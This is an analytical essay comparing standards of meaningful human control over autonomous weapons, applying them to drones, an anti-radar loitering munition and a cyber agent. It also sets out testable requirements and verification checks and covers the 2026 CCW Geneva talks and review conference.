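Two weapons reviewers can agree on every fact about an anti-radar munition and still disagree about whether people control it, because they apply different standards. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, finds three official formulas in use among Australia's coalition partners alone. The wider debate has produced four main standards:

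- individual approval, under which a person must decide on each attack
- graded control, under which the human involvement required depends on the target, the place and the duration
- process control, under which people exercise judgment at several stages, from design to command
- the reasons standard, under which the system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and at least one person must understand it and answer for it

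### Individual approval

Article 36, the British organisation that popularised the phrase "meaningful human control", described three elements of it in 2013, all of which must be present in an attack. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar, sets them out in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. First, the people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting the target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. Second, a human operator must start the attack with a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

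Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) report in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, insists on a "near-time decision" by a human operator to start each attack. A launch two hours before the strike would not meet this standard.

Heather Roff, who helped Article 36 develop the concept from 2014, reads it much more loosely. In *Magnifying human confusion*, a blog article from CERL, an American centre for ethics and law, she writes that the concept applies to an attack as a whole and never required a person to pull the trigger for every shot. She understands human control as a set of processes and rules, equivalent to the "appropriate human judgment" of American policy. The comparison below uses Asaro's version because Roff's leads to much the same verdicts as process control.

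### Graded control

Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, think no single rule can suit both a missile-defence system and a drone over a city. They distinguish five levels of control in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019).

| Level | What the person does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | Does not select targets |
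| L2 | Chooses from a list of targets | Suggests the list |
| L3 | Approves or rejects the target | Selects the target |
| L4 | Watches and can abort the attack | Selects and attacks the target |
| L5 | Sets the goals of the mission beforehand | Selects and attacks the target with no further human involvement |

Every weapon must meet L1 or L2 unless states have agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use. The exceptions depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest in a later paper, *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, that L4 could be enough for a system that only shoots down incoming shells and missiles. L3 could be enough for a target that people chose during planning, if an operator confirms that nothing important has changed. It could also be enough for attacks on soldiers in a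 desert or on the high seas, because the person who approves the attack can check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. L5 is unacceptable unless the limits on time and area are so tight that each choice of target is really the operator's.

They apply this to several existing weapons. A missile that locks on to a target its operator has selected meets L1. So does a salvo fired at a specific line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. The British Brimstone missile is harder to classify because in one mode it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that the operator has drawn. The operator has to believe that there are targets in the box, since the missile cannot circle and wait, but the missile still selects what to hit. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for it. An earlier Brimstone that had only this mode did not meet the rules of engagement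 in Afghanistan, so the RAF ordered a modification that let crews pick the target with a laser.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, proposes a more flexible version. Under this version, users must be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects where they use it, and must exercise judgment and intent in the specific attack. Three kinds of measure help them do so.

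| What people control | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon | A narrow target type, a small search area, a short search, automatic shutdown | A sensor may not detect that a soldier has surrendered or that civilians now use an object |
| The surroundings | Exclusion zones, barriers, warnings | Hard to enforce where civilians live |
| The interaction between person and machine | Live video, a veto, remote shutdown | Needs a working link, time and an attentive person |

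Supervision can take more people than armies expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely:

Nh = Nv + Np + 1

Here Nv is the number of vehicles, Np is the number of payloads they carry, and the last person is a safety officer. One drone with one payload needs three people, and four such drones need nine. The workload formula that gave a limit of four drones per operator was based only on that operator's time, while Murphy and Burke's formula also includes people to watch the payloads and the safety of the whole operation.

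In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those with unpredictable effects. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits, which Amoroso and Tamburrini take to include human supervision with a veto. They agree with much of this position but object that it permits any autonomous weapon that falls outside the two bans and meets the limits. Their own rule forbids any departure from L1 or L2 that states have not already agreed to.

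The ban on targeting people rests on a practical argument, that a soldier's legal status can change in seconds, and on a moral one, which the philosopher Susanne Burri rejects. She compares an autonomous weapon to a lion, which does nothing disrespectful when it hunts its prey. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that her view reduces the decision to kill to a check on whether the target is lawful. If Burri is right, an autonomous weapon that could reliably recognise surrender would be no worse than one that attacks radars, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini's objection would still apply to it.

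### Process control

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" imposes duties long before an attack. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires the Department of Defense to test the hardware and software, try the weapon in realistic conditions, and establish training and doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service, a 2018 American paper explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no fixed level of judgment suits every situation. Human Rights Watch criticises the 2023 edition for keeping the first edition's ambiguities. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would add a reference to "ultimate human responsibility", but that concerns who answers for an attack more than what they must know beforehand.

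Merel Ekelhof gives the best argument for looking beyond the operator. Her 2018 ICRC blog article, *Autonomous weapons*, draws on interviews with practitioners and describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound at night in heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target and estimated the civilian harm. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses a switch when the computer indicates the best moment. The bomb then steers itself by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound and makes no legal assessment of it.

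A reviewer who looks only at the cockpit would find very little control in this routine attack. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed across many people and that the useful question is whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions.

Trabucco extends this to the whole life of the weapon, from design through operational planning to the attack. She imagines an AI-equipped Reaper that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will reach a residential area within 15 seconds. The drone requests permission to fire, but with three seconds left the operator is still thinking, and it fires anyway, killing six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks the public would be wrong to ask only about the operator, because developers and a campaign planner also made choices that led to the strike.

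She is right that they bear some of the responsibility. But the most important of those choices was to let the drone proceed if the operator did not respond, which took the decision away from the operator. People can use their control at an early stage to remove control from a later one, so counting the human decisions in a weapon's history does not measure how much control remains at the end. Trabucco does not claim that the stages add up to meaningful human control, and she sets no threshold for it.

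### The reasons standard

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from philosophical work on when people are responsible for their actions. Someone with a phobia may see a good reason to leave the house but be unable to act on it. A weapon can have a similar defect if its behaviour would not change when the reasons for the attack disappeared.

Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts in its environment. For example, a drone tasked with checking for children must correctly detect whether any are present, and it must change what it does when their presence or absence changes the case for attacking. Good test results alone do not prove that a system meets this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, which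 was in the background of most of the wolf photographs.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commander is responsible for its use, and the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do, nobody meets the condition.

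This is a test of whether people control a weapon, not of whether they use it decently. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot distinguish civilians from combatants and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the attack is unlawful but can still be under meaningful human control.

### The four systems compared

The next table lists the features that matter for the verdicts. Its entries apply when the operator has locked the attack drone on to one vehicle and the munition searches for two hours without a radio link.

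| System | Timing | Operator distance | Embodiment | Ability to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Until shortly before impact | Thousands of km, with live video | Physical | Good if someone questions the crew's interpretation |
| Short-range attack drone | Until the final approach, then perhaps a veto | Several km | Physical | Good when choosing the vehicle, poor in the last seconds |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Before launch only | Up to the munition's range | Physical, with one warhead | Good on target type and area, poor on what is near the radar |
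| Self-spreading cyber-attack agent | Before release only | No operator after release | Software, with physical effects | Good on the trigger, poor on where it spreads |

The four standards agree most about the Reaper and least about the systems that nobody can contact.

| System | Individual approval | Graded control | Process control | Reasons standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Passes | Passes at L1 | Passes with sound training and planning | Passes if the crew responds to new evidence |
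| Short-range attack drone | Passes | Passes at L1 | Passes if tests included a lost link | Uncertain for the last 500 metres |
| Anti-radar loitering munition | Fails | Fails for Amoroso and Tamburrini, may pass in an empty area for Boulanin and colleagues | Can pass | Fails near civilians, can pass in an empty area |
| Self-spreading cyber-attack agent | Fails | Fails at L5 | Outside the American directive | Can pass with a precise trigger |

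The attack drone gets a different verdict under the reasons standard because that standard requires control until impact, whereas individual approval and L1 require only that a person choose the vehicle. After that choice, the drone may be unable to respond if a bus stops beside the vehicle. This gap is small when it lasts a few seconds. It would be large if the software could search for another vehicle after losing its link, because the drone would then also fail individual approval and move from L1 to L5. If it could search for soldiers, the ICRC's proposed ban would cover it.

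Verdicts on the munition depend on whether choosing a type of target counts as choosing a target. Asaro, Amoroso and Tamburrini think it does not, so in their view the munition is making a decision that a person should make. Boulanin and colleagues care more about whether users can predict the weapon's effects. They accept that an autonomous weapon used against objects may not need supervision in narrow circumstances where limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep civilians safe. An enforced exclusion zone in a desert might qualify. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's reading, the ICRC's later position would still require a human veto there, which is impossible for a munition without a communications link.

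The munition can pass process control anywhere its commanders judge the risk acceptable, because their earlier judgment counts. The place matters more under the reasons standard, because the munition responds only to radar signals. That is a serious defect in a town, but it matters less in an empty desert, where there are no civilians. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this difference, since they accept that a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists could remain under control in a lane without any.

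The cyber-attack agent fails individual approval because one decision to release it can cause damage in many places that nobody has approved. The American directive does not apply because it excludes cyber capabilities, though a reviewer could still apply Ekelhof's or Trabucco's approach. The agent does well under the reasons standard. A program that checks for one rare configuration before doing any damage responds closely to its makers' reasons, and those makers presumably understand it. But a program that damages almost every computer it reaches could also pass, if its makers intended that. A reviewer using this standard must therefore state whose reasons count. If the reasons must include those in the law of war, the indiscriminate program fails.

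### When a person approves the wrong attack

The 2021 Kabul strike is a hard case for the standard of individual approval. People had hours to decide and still chose the wrong car, yet the attack would count as being under meaningful human control if a positive action were enough.

Article 36's defenders can reply that the strike cell lacked adequate information, so the attack fails on another of the three elements. This is a good reply, but it makes the test much harder to apply. The strike cell believed its information was adequate, and a reviewer cannot detect such a failure from a diagram showing a person in front of the launch button. Boulanin and colleagues similarly argue that if people merely rubber-stamp targets proposed by software, the system may be an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

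Individual approval can also be too strict. It would forbid Israel's Iron Dome from shooting down rockets automatically, although Amoroso and Tamburrini note that governments have not challenged this use. Trabucco adds that requiring approval gives up the speed that armies want from autonomy. Supporters could make an exception for missile defence, where the target is an object and there may be no time to get approval. But they would be basing that exception on the type of target and the time available, and so conceding the main argument for graded control.

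### When a rule forbids the safer attack

Amoroso and Tamburrini's version of graded control has the opposite difficulty. Suppose an army launches an unsupervised munition against a radar in a remote desert, with a search time of one hour. The munition almost certainly harms no civilians, yet it operates at L5 and fails the standard unless an hour counts as "severely limited". A piloted strike on a car in a crowded street meets L1. The level measures who selects the target, but the danger to civilians also depends on many other things.

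Defenders of a strict default can reply that the piloted strike still has to satisfy the ordinary law, which may well forbid it, and that commanders are often too confident that a desert is empty. A strict default also prevents an army from using a weapon first and arguing about it later. Its drawback is that exceptions require consensus among states, so a single government could block an exception for a system like Iron Dome.

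Boulanin and colleagues avoid this by letting users combine measures to suit the situation. But they do not say how much certainty is "reasonable", so two honest reviewers could judge the same desert launch differently. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule is easier to check, but it fits the actual danger less well than Boulanin and colleagues' SIPRI–ICRC test.

### When a search lasts nine hours

Process control looks weakest when a weapon searches for a long time. The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli anti-radar munition, can search for up to nine hours. At the illustrative rate of one civilian arrival every two hours, the chance that at least one civilian arrives during a nine-hour search is about 99%.

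Suppose the designers tested the weapon thoroughly, the planners chose a quiet area, and a trained commander authorised the launch, but in the eighth hour after launch the enemy parks the target radar beside a school. People exercised judgment at every stage, but none of them can respond to the new risk to the school.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a defence of autonomous weapons by the legal writer Mark Roorda. He argues that commanders who follow proper targeting procedures, such as NATO's, will use an autonomous weapon only where it can be expected to behave as they intend, and that they are responsible for what happens if they use it elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require a person close to the strike. But they doubt that a commander can reliably judge the weapon's accuracy, its software, the enemy's ability to tamper with it, the presence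 of civilians and the skill of the crew all at once. Following a procedure that requires this knowledge does not give it to the commander.

The pilot in Ekelhof's F-16 example knew as little about the target as the munition's user does, but other people had examined that particular compound, estimated the harm from bombing it and approved the attack. Nobody has made those judgments about a radar that the munition finds beside a school in its eighth hour, so the example does not support the munition's defenders. Dividing decisions among many people can preserve control only if one of them makes each decision. Boulanin and colleagues accordingly insist that involvement at earlier stages cannot replace measures that let users judge the specific attack.

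A defender could still say, correctly, that nine hours is the maximum and that a sensible commander would set a shorter search. The case for the munition then rests more on limits to time and area, as graded control requires, than on the number of people involved in developing it.

### Measuring whether a system responds to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that someone must set a threshold for how reliably a system has to respond to reasons. Without knowing that threshold, a reviewer cannot fail a weapon for insufficient responsiveness. They also leave open which reasons are relevant and whose they are.

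Choosing a threshold solves only part of the problem. Suppose an army decides that an attack drone must break off when a child appears, and accepts at most one failure in 1,000. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n successful tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Failure rate to rule out | Successful tests needed, with no failures |
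|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |

These tests would all have to resemble the real attack. Nearly 3,000 successes in summer would not show how the drone would behave in snow, in smoke or in a town where children wear unfamiliar clothes. The wolf software would have passed any number of tests that used the wrong backgrounds.

Other philosophers have tried to make the standard easier to use. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio work towards design requirements for cars that switch between a human driver and an autopilot. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tries to resolve an ambiguity in the original account. Such work can clarify what to measure, but weapon designers can't rely on traffic rules and millions of ordinary journeys as car designers can, and they face an enemy who will try to make the weapon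 fail.

Tracing is easier to check than tracking. A reviewer can ask a commander how the weapon could go wrong, compare the answer with the developers' test reports, and ask who would be held accountable for a mistake. The reviewer needs no threshold or statistics to conclude that a weapon nobody can explain fails the tracing standard.

### Whether one feature can settle the verdict

Timing comes closest to settling on its own whether a human is in control, because Asaro's version of individual approval rules out any decision made too long before the strike. The other standards allow exceptions, and even under Asaro's test a prompt decision fails if the person lacks the information to make it.

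None of the four standards sets a maximum distance between operator and machine. Roff points out that just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how to fight, does not require combatants to be physically close. Embodiment often determines which rules apply but not how much control people have, since both a physical munition and a program can be impossible to call back.

Strong control in one area can sometimes make up for weak control in another. Boulanin and colleagues expect reviewers to rely more on some measures when others are weak. For example, a commander who cannot supervise a munition can shorten its search, narrow the type of target it may attack and keep civilians out of the area. This substitution makes sense because these measures reduce the same danger that a veto would address.

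Averaging scores makes much less sense when a strength does nothing to correct a weakness. Suppose a reviewer scores a piloted drone out of 10, with 9 for timing, 8 for the link, 8 for the picture and 1 for the crew's ability to decide. The drone gets a respectable average of 6.5, but the crew will use the good link to carry out bad decisions. A reviewer should set a minimum score for the ability to decide and fail any system that falls below it, whatever its average.

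Some forms of control also last longer than others. Jamming can stop an operator from vetoing an attack, but a short search time and a narrow target type still apply once they are set in the weapon.

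## Writing requirements and rules for human control

A reviewer's verdict has little effect until someone turns it into a requirement that engineers can build to and testers can check. One such requirement is "The drone shall strike within 20 seconds of the operator's last decision or break off," which testers can check with a stopwatch. "The operator shall keep meaningful control" is too vague, because two honest testers could watch the same flight and disagree about whether the drone met it. The best time to write such requirements is before an army buys the weapon. A SIPRI notice carried by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), describes procurement as the phase in which armed forces specify how people and machines will interact.

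### The expert study's design map

Van Diggelen and colleagues sorted the constructs from their interviews into a map for designers that has three layers of requirements. The examples in the table are illustrative and do not come from the study.

| Layer | Where the requirement comes from | Example for an attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The problem to solve, or what the people involved want | The crew must stay hidden |
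| Design | An engineer's decision about how to solve it | Software takes over the last 500 metres |
| Derived | A consequence of the design, often unstated at the start | The operator must check for civilians before handing over |

The researchers counted 6 functional, 6 design and 3 derived requirements, 15 in total. They write that they sorted all 17 shared constructs, but they do not explain the difference. The map also includes visibility, which is not one of the 17. If visibility counts among the 15, at least three constructs were dropped or renamed. The researchers acknowledge that some requirements could have gone in more than one layer. The map is therefore more useful for tracing how one choice affects another than as a complete checklist.

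If the crew must stay hidden, the drone has to transmit as little as possible, because radio signals would help the enemy find the crew. With less contact, the software has to do more by itself. The operator then no longer has to follow the flight in real time, and knows less about what is happening around the target.

A designer can break this chain, for example by replacing the radio link with a fibre-optic cable. Even when a drone is highly autonomous, an operator who can still abort the attack needs to know as much about the target as one who flies the drone by hand. If a designer removed the video because high autonomy seemed to make awareness unnecessary, the operator's ability to abort would be useless.

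The experts' average ratings of the eight systems varied widely on the six design requirements. Van Diggelen and colleagues take this as a sign that designers have much freedom, but accept that the variation partly reflects the interview method. Their map shows choices that affect human control but gives no acceptable values for them.

### Sample requirements for an attack drone

The next table gives illustrative values for the short-range attack drone, which covers its last 500 metres in 18 seconds at 100 km/h. An army would have to set its own values for each model and place.

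| Requirement | Test | What failure looks like | Military cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: the drone strikes within 20 seconds of the operator's choice of vehicle, or breaks off | Time its approach in strong winds and against moving vehicles | It misses, circles and attacks again after 35 seconds | The operator needs a working link until the drone is close to the target |
| Area: if it loses sight of the vehicle, it looks only within 50 metres of the last position, for up to 3 seconds | Drive the vehicle behind a building and bring out a similar one | It attacks the second vehicle | Vehicles can escape into woods or smoke |
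| Target types: the software locks on only to listed military vehicles, never to people | Show it ambulances, tractors and people in poor light | It locks on to a tractor | Crews must steer by hand to hit an armed pickup |
| Link loss: it breaks off and disarms within 1 second, unless a commander has authorised it to continue against the chosen vehicle | Cut the link at many points in the approach | It continues without authorisation, or turns towards something else | A jammer can protect the target |
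| Abort: a command sent at least 3 seconds before impact disarms the warhead | Send the command at random moments, with and without jamming | The screen shows "aborted" but the warhead is still live | Each drone needs a more complex and expensive fuze |
| Workload: each operator has only one drone in its final approach | Run an exercise in which a civilian walks up to one of several targets | The operator is watching another drone and does not react | Twelve simultaneous strikes need twelve operators |

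The time limit is harder to meet when the target is moving away. The operator can hand over to the software about 560 metres from a parked vehicle. If the vehicle is driving away at 60 km/h, the drone gains on it at only 40 km/h and would need 45 seconds to close a gap of 500 metres. The operator would have to keep control until the gap was about 220 metres, and a jammer on the vehicle may have cut the link by then.

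If the operator takes 3 seconds to notice a child and decide to stop, and must send the abort command at least 3 seconds before impact, the child must appear at least 6 seconds before impact. In an 18-second approach, the operator can therefore respond only to what appears in the first 12 seconds.

Testers also have to decide how many failed aborts they will accept. To show with 95% confidence that the command fails less than once in 100 attempts, they need 299 successes and no failures. If they want to allow one failure, they need n flights such that:

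(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

Here p is 0.01. The first term is the chance of no failures if the true failure rate is 1 in 100, and the second is the chance of exactly one. The smallest n that works is 473. Testers must choose between the two plans before the first flight, because extending the test whenever a drone fails gives a bad drone extra chances to pass. They can use dummy warheads and fly the same drones again.

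The list of target types would contain what lawyers call military objectives by nature, such as tanks and military radars. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that these are safer targets for an autonomous weapon because their status seldom changes. A civilian bus, for example, is a military objective while it carries soldiers, but may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes. The attack drone's operator chooses the vehicle, so the list is only a second safeguard, but it would matter far more if the software could search for targets.

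The requirement on link loss will probably cause the most argument, because a drone that always breaks off its attack when the link is lost loses most of the benefit of terminal guidance. As an exception, a commander may authorise the drone to continue where civilians are unlikely to appear. But if commanders authorise this for every flight, the requirement has no effect. A reviewer should ask how often they have authorised it, and where.

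### Telling a piloted drone from an autonomous one

Even a well-written requirement is of limited use to outsiders who cannot tell whether an army follows it. A piloted drone and an autonomous one can have the same airframe, camera and computer. A semi-autonomous weapon that follows a vehicle chosen by its operator may need only a software update to search for vehicles by itself. The update would make the weapon autonomous without changing its appearance.

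Watching the machine may not help much either in judging whether a person controls it. In *Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026), 50 people watched clips of a humanoid robot controlled by either a person or an AI. They rated each clip from −10 (AI) to 10 (human), and the average ratings for the two conditions differed by only 0.34 points. They often judged by timing and by how well speech, face and gestures matched. A drone offers fewer such clues, although a trained investigator with flight data would have more evidence than these viewers, whose clips lasted between 5 and 40 seconds. The study is preliminary and concerns conversation, so its results are only suggestive for weapons.

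Logs, inspections and limits on use each provide a different check.

| Check | What it can show | How an army could evade it | Who can use it most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | When the operator chose the target and what the video showed | Withhold the log, or lose it with the drone | The army's own commanders and investigators |
| Inspections | Which software a drone carries on the day | Install other software afterwards | Buyers and weapons reviewers |
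| Limits on use | Whether an attack hit a forbidden place or type of target | Blame someone else, or deny that the weapon was autonomous | Outside investigators |

A ground station can keep a log even though the drone destroys itself. To help reveal tampering, each entry can include a hash of the previous one, a short code calculated from its contents. Anyone who alters an old entry then has to recalculate every later hash, and an independent copy of the latest hash would expose the change. But hashes cannot prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. The ground station also receives nothing after the link fails, so the log is most likely to be incomplete in the final seconds, when a reviewer most needs it.

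Inspectors can also use hashes, by comparing the software on a drone with the version that reviewers approved. They don't have to read secret code to do this, but they need direct access to the drone's memory, since altered software could report a false hash. They can check a sample as well. If 5% of a large stock of drones carry forbidden software, the chance that n randomly chosen drones include at least one of them is:

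P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Checking 59 drones gives a 95% chance of finding one. This assumes the army shows the inspectors its whole stock, and it doesn't cover what crews install after the inspection.

Limits on use are easiest to check when violations leave traces. If drones with terminal guidance were banned in towns, investigators would only need to find the wreckage of one there. If only their search mode were banned in towns, investigators would also have to prove that it was on. The broader ban is easier to enforce, but it would forbid some attacks in which an operator chose a lawful target and nothing changed before impact.

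Governments are unlikely to give foreigners much access to logs or code. In September 2026 Türkiye said in Geneva that states should not have to share source code or training data, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. An army can demand logs and inspections from its own units and suppliers, but an international agreement will probably have to rely more on limits on how weapons are used.

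### The text adopted in Geneva in September 2026

Türkiye was speaking at the last session of a group of governmental experts that had worked since 2024 on elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. The group belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states have restricted weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. It adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus, officially on 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

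Delegates changed the text considerably in the final week. The ICRC's working paper describes the July draft. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describe the revised text.

| Subject | July draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Time and area | Paragraph 32 bans any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law requires | Keeps restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law |
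| Intervention | Paragraph 36 requires human judgement and control, with four practical measures | Keeps control and human judgement, with measures for exercising them |
| Software | Paragraphs 38 and 39 require realistic testing and adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable functions | Keeps measures to reduce risk, but drops predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability |

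These accounts give no sign of a maximum number of minutes or square kilometres. The group had discussed such limits for years. Its 2023 report called on states to limit target types and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the GGE on LAWS, had a clause limiting target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. Neither the chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's list of cuts mentions that clause, so anyone drafting national rules would need to check paragraph 36 of the adopted report to see whether it was kept. Even without the clause, an army that has to limit a weapon's effects will often need to limit how long and over what area the weapon searches.

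The cuts to the software provisions removed several properties that would help a reviewer check whether people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. The adopted report still keeps that understanding as an aim. In den Bosch told a preparatory meeting that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement for it (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaigners, had argued that such understanding depends partly on predictability, reliability and traceability. A national requirement can restore the dropped properties, for example by demanding a log and a maximum failure rate.

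Paragraph 25, which describes the weapons the text covers, also matters for software. Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the words "is capable of" decide whether a weapon fits the description, whatever its purpose or main function. As under the American definition, a drone with a search-and-attack mode is covered even if its crew leaves the mode off. A drone without that mode becomes covered once an update adds it, so reviewers need to look at a weapon again after every update that affects targeting.

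In den Bosch also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon falls within paragraph 25. The anti-radar munition is clearly covered, but a homing missile fired at one particular column of vehicles seems to be excluded, even though its seeker selects the vehicle. On this point the Geneva text is closer to the American definition than to the ICRC's.

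Paragraph 36 is less clear about how much intervention it requires. Türkiye said that paragraph 36(d) still allows autonomous functions within limits a person authorised beforehand, and that control need not be constant or direct. An army could cite this reading to justify the anti-radar munition. Türkiye also considers that the report creates no legal obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. Its statement is not the group's agreed interpretation, but it shows that governments can accept the same text and read it differently.

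### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group asked the CCW's seventh review conference to endorse its elements and decide what to do next. Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Because the CCW decides by consensus, a single objection could have blocked the proposal.

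Early on 21 November 2026 the conference agreed on a compromise that gives a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate, and campaigners quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) considered the result the lowest common denominator.

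Supporters of binding rules cite several counts of state support, which measure different things. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. In October, in a UN General Assembly committee where every UN member can vote, 163 states backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Neither group can overrule an objection in the CCW.

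### Whether the rules should be binding

Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that without common rules, governments will interpret the law in their own ways and weaken it. The different readings of paragraph 36 support this argument. Some governments also think new rules are needed to close gaps in accountability, because humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines (ThePrint). Under a treaty, prosecutors would still have to prove what a commander intended or knew, but if the treaty set a maximum search time, they could at least check whether the commander had exceeded it.

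Russia told the same preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full and that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance, but wants each state to decide the forms and methods. The dispute is therefore mainly about who decides how much control is enough. Existing law forbids an attack with excessive civilian harm, but it does not specify whether two hours is too long for a weapon to search for a target. Opponents of new rules can reasonably answer that no single time limit suits both a desert and a city. A treaty could meet this objection by requiring each state to set and record limits for each weapon and place, though it would then depend on states choosing sensible ones.

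Opponents of binding rules also argue that compliance is hard to verify. A government that obeyed a strict rule on link loss would lose strikes to jamming, while an enemy could break the same rule with an undetected software update. This objection is serious for binding rules about software behavior but weaker for limits on places and targets, which investigators can check at least partly from the wreckage and the victims. States have also accepted binding rules without inspections before, such as the CCW protocol adopted in 1995 that bans blinding laser weapons. However, armies that had little need for such lasers gave up little by accepting that ban, whereas many armies now depend on autonomy to defeat jamming.

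If one state blocks a binding protocol in 2028, its supporters could negotiate elsewhere. Governments did this for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after CCW talks produced less than they wanted. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* points out that all the major military powers are parties to the CCW. Supporters may therefore have to choose between a stricter treaty without the largest armies and a weaker agreement that includes them.
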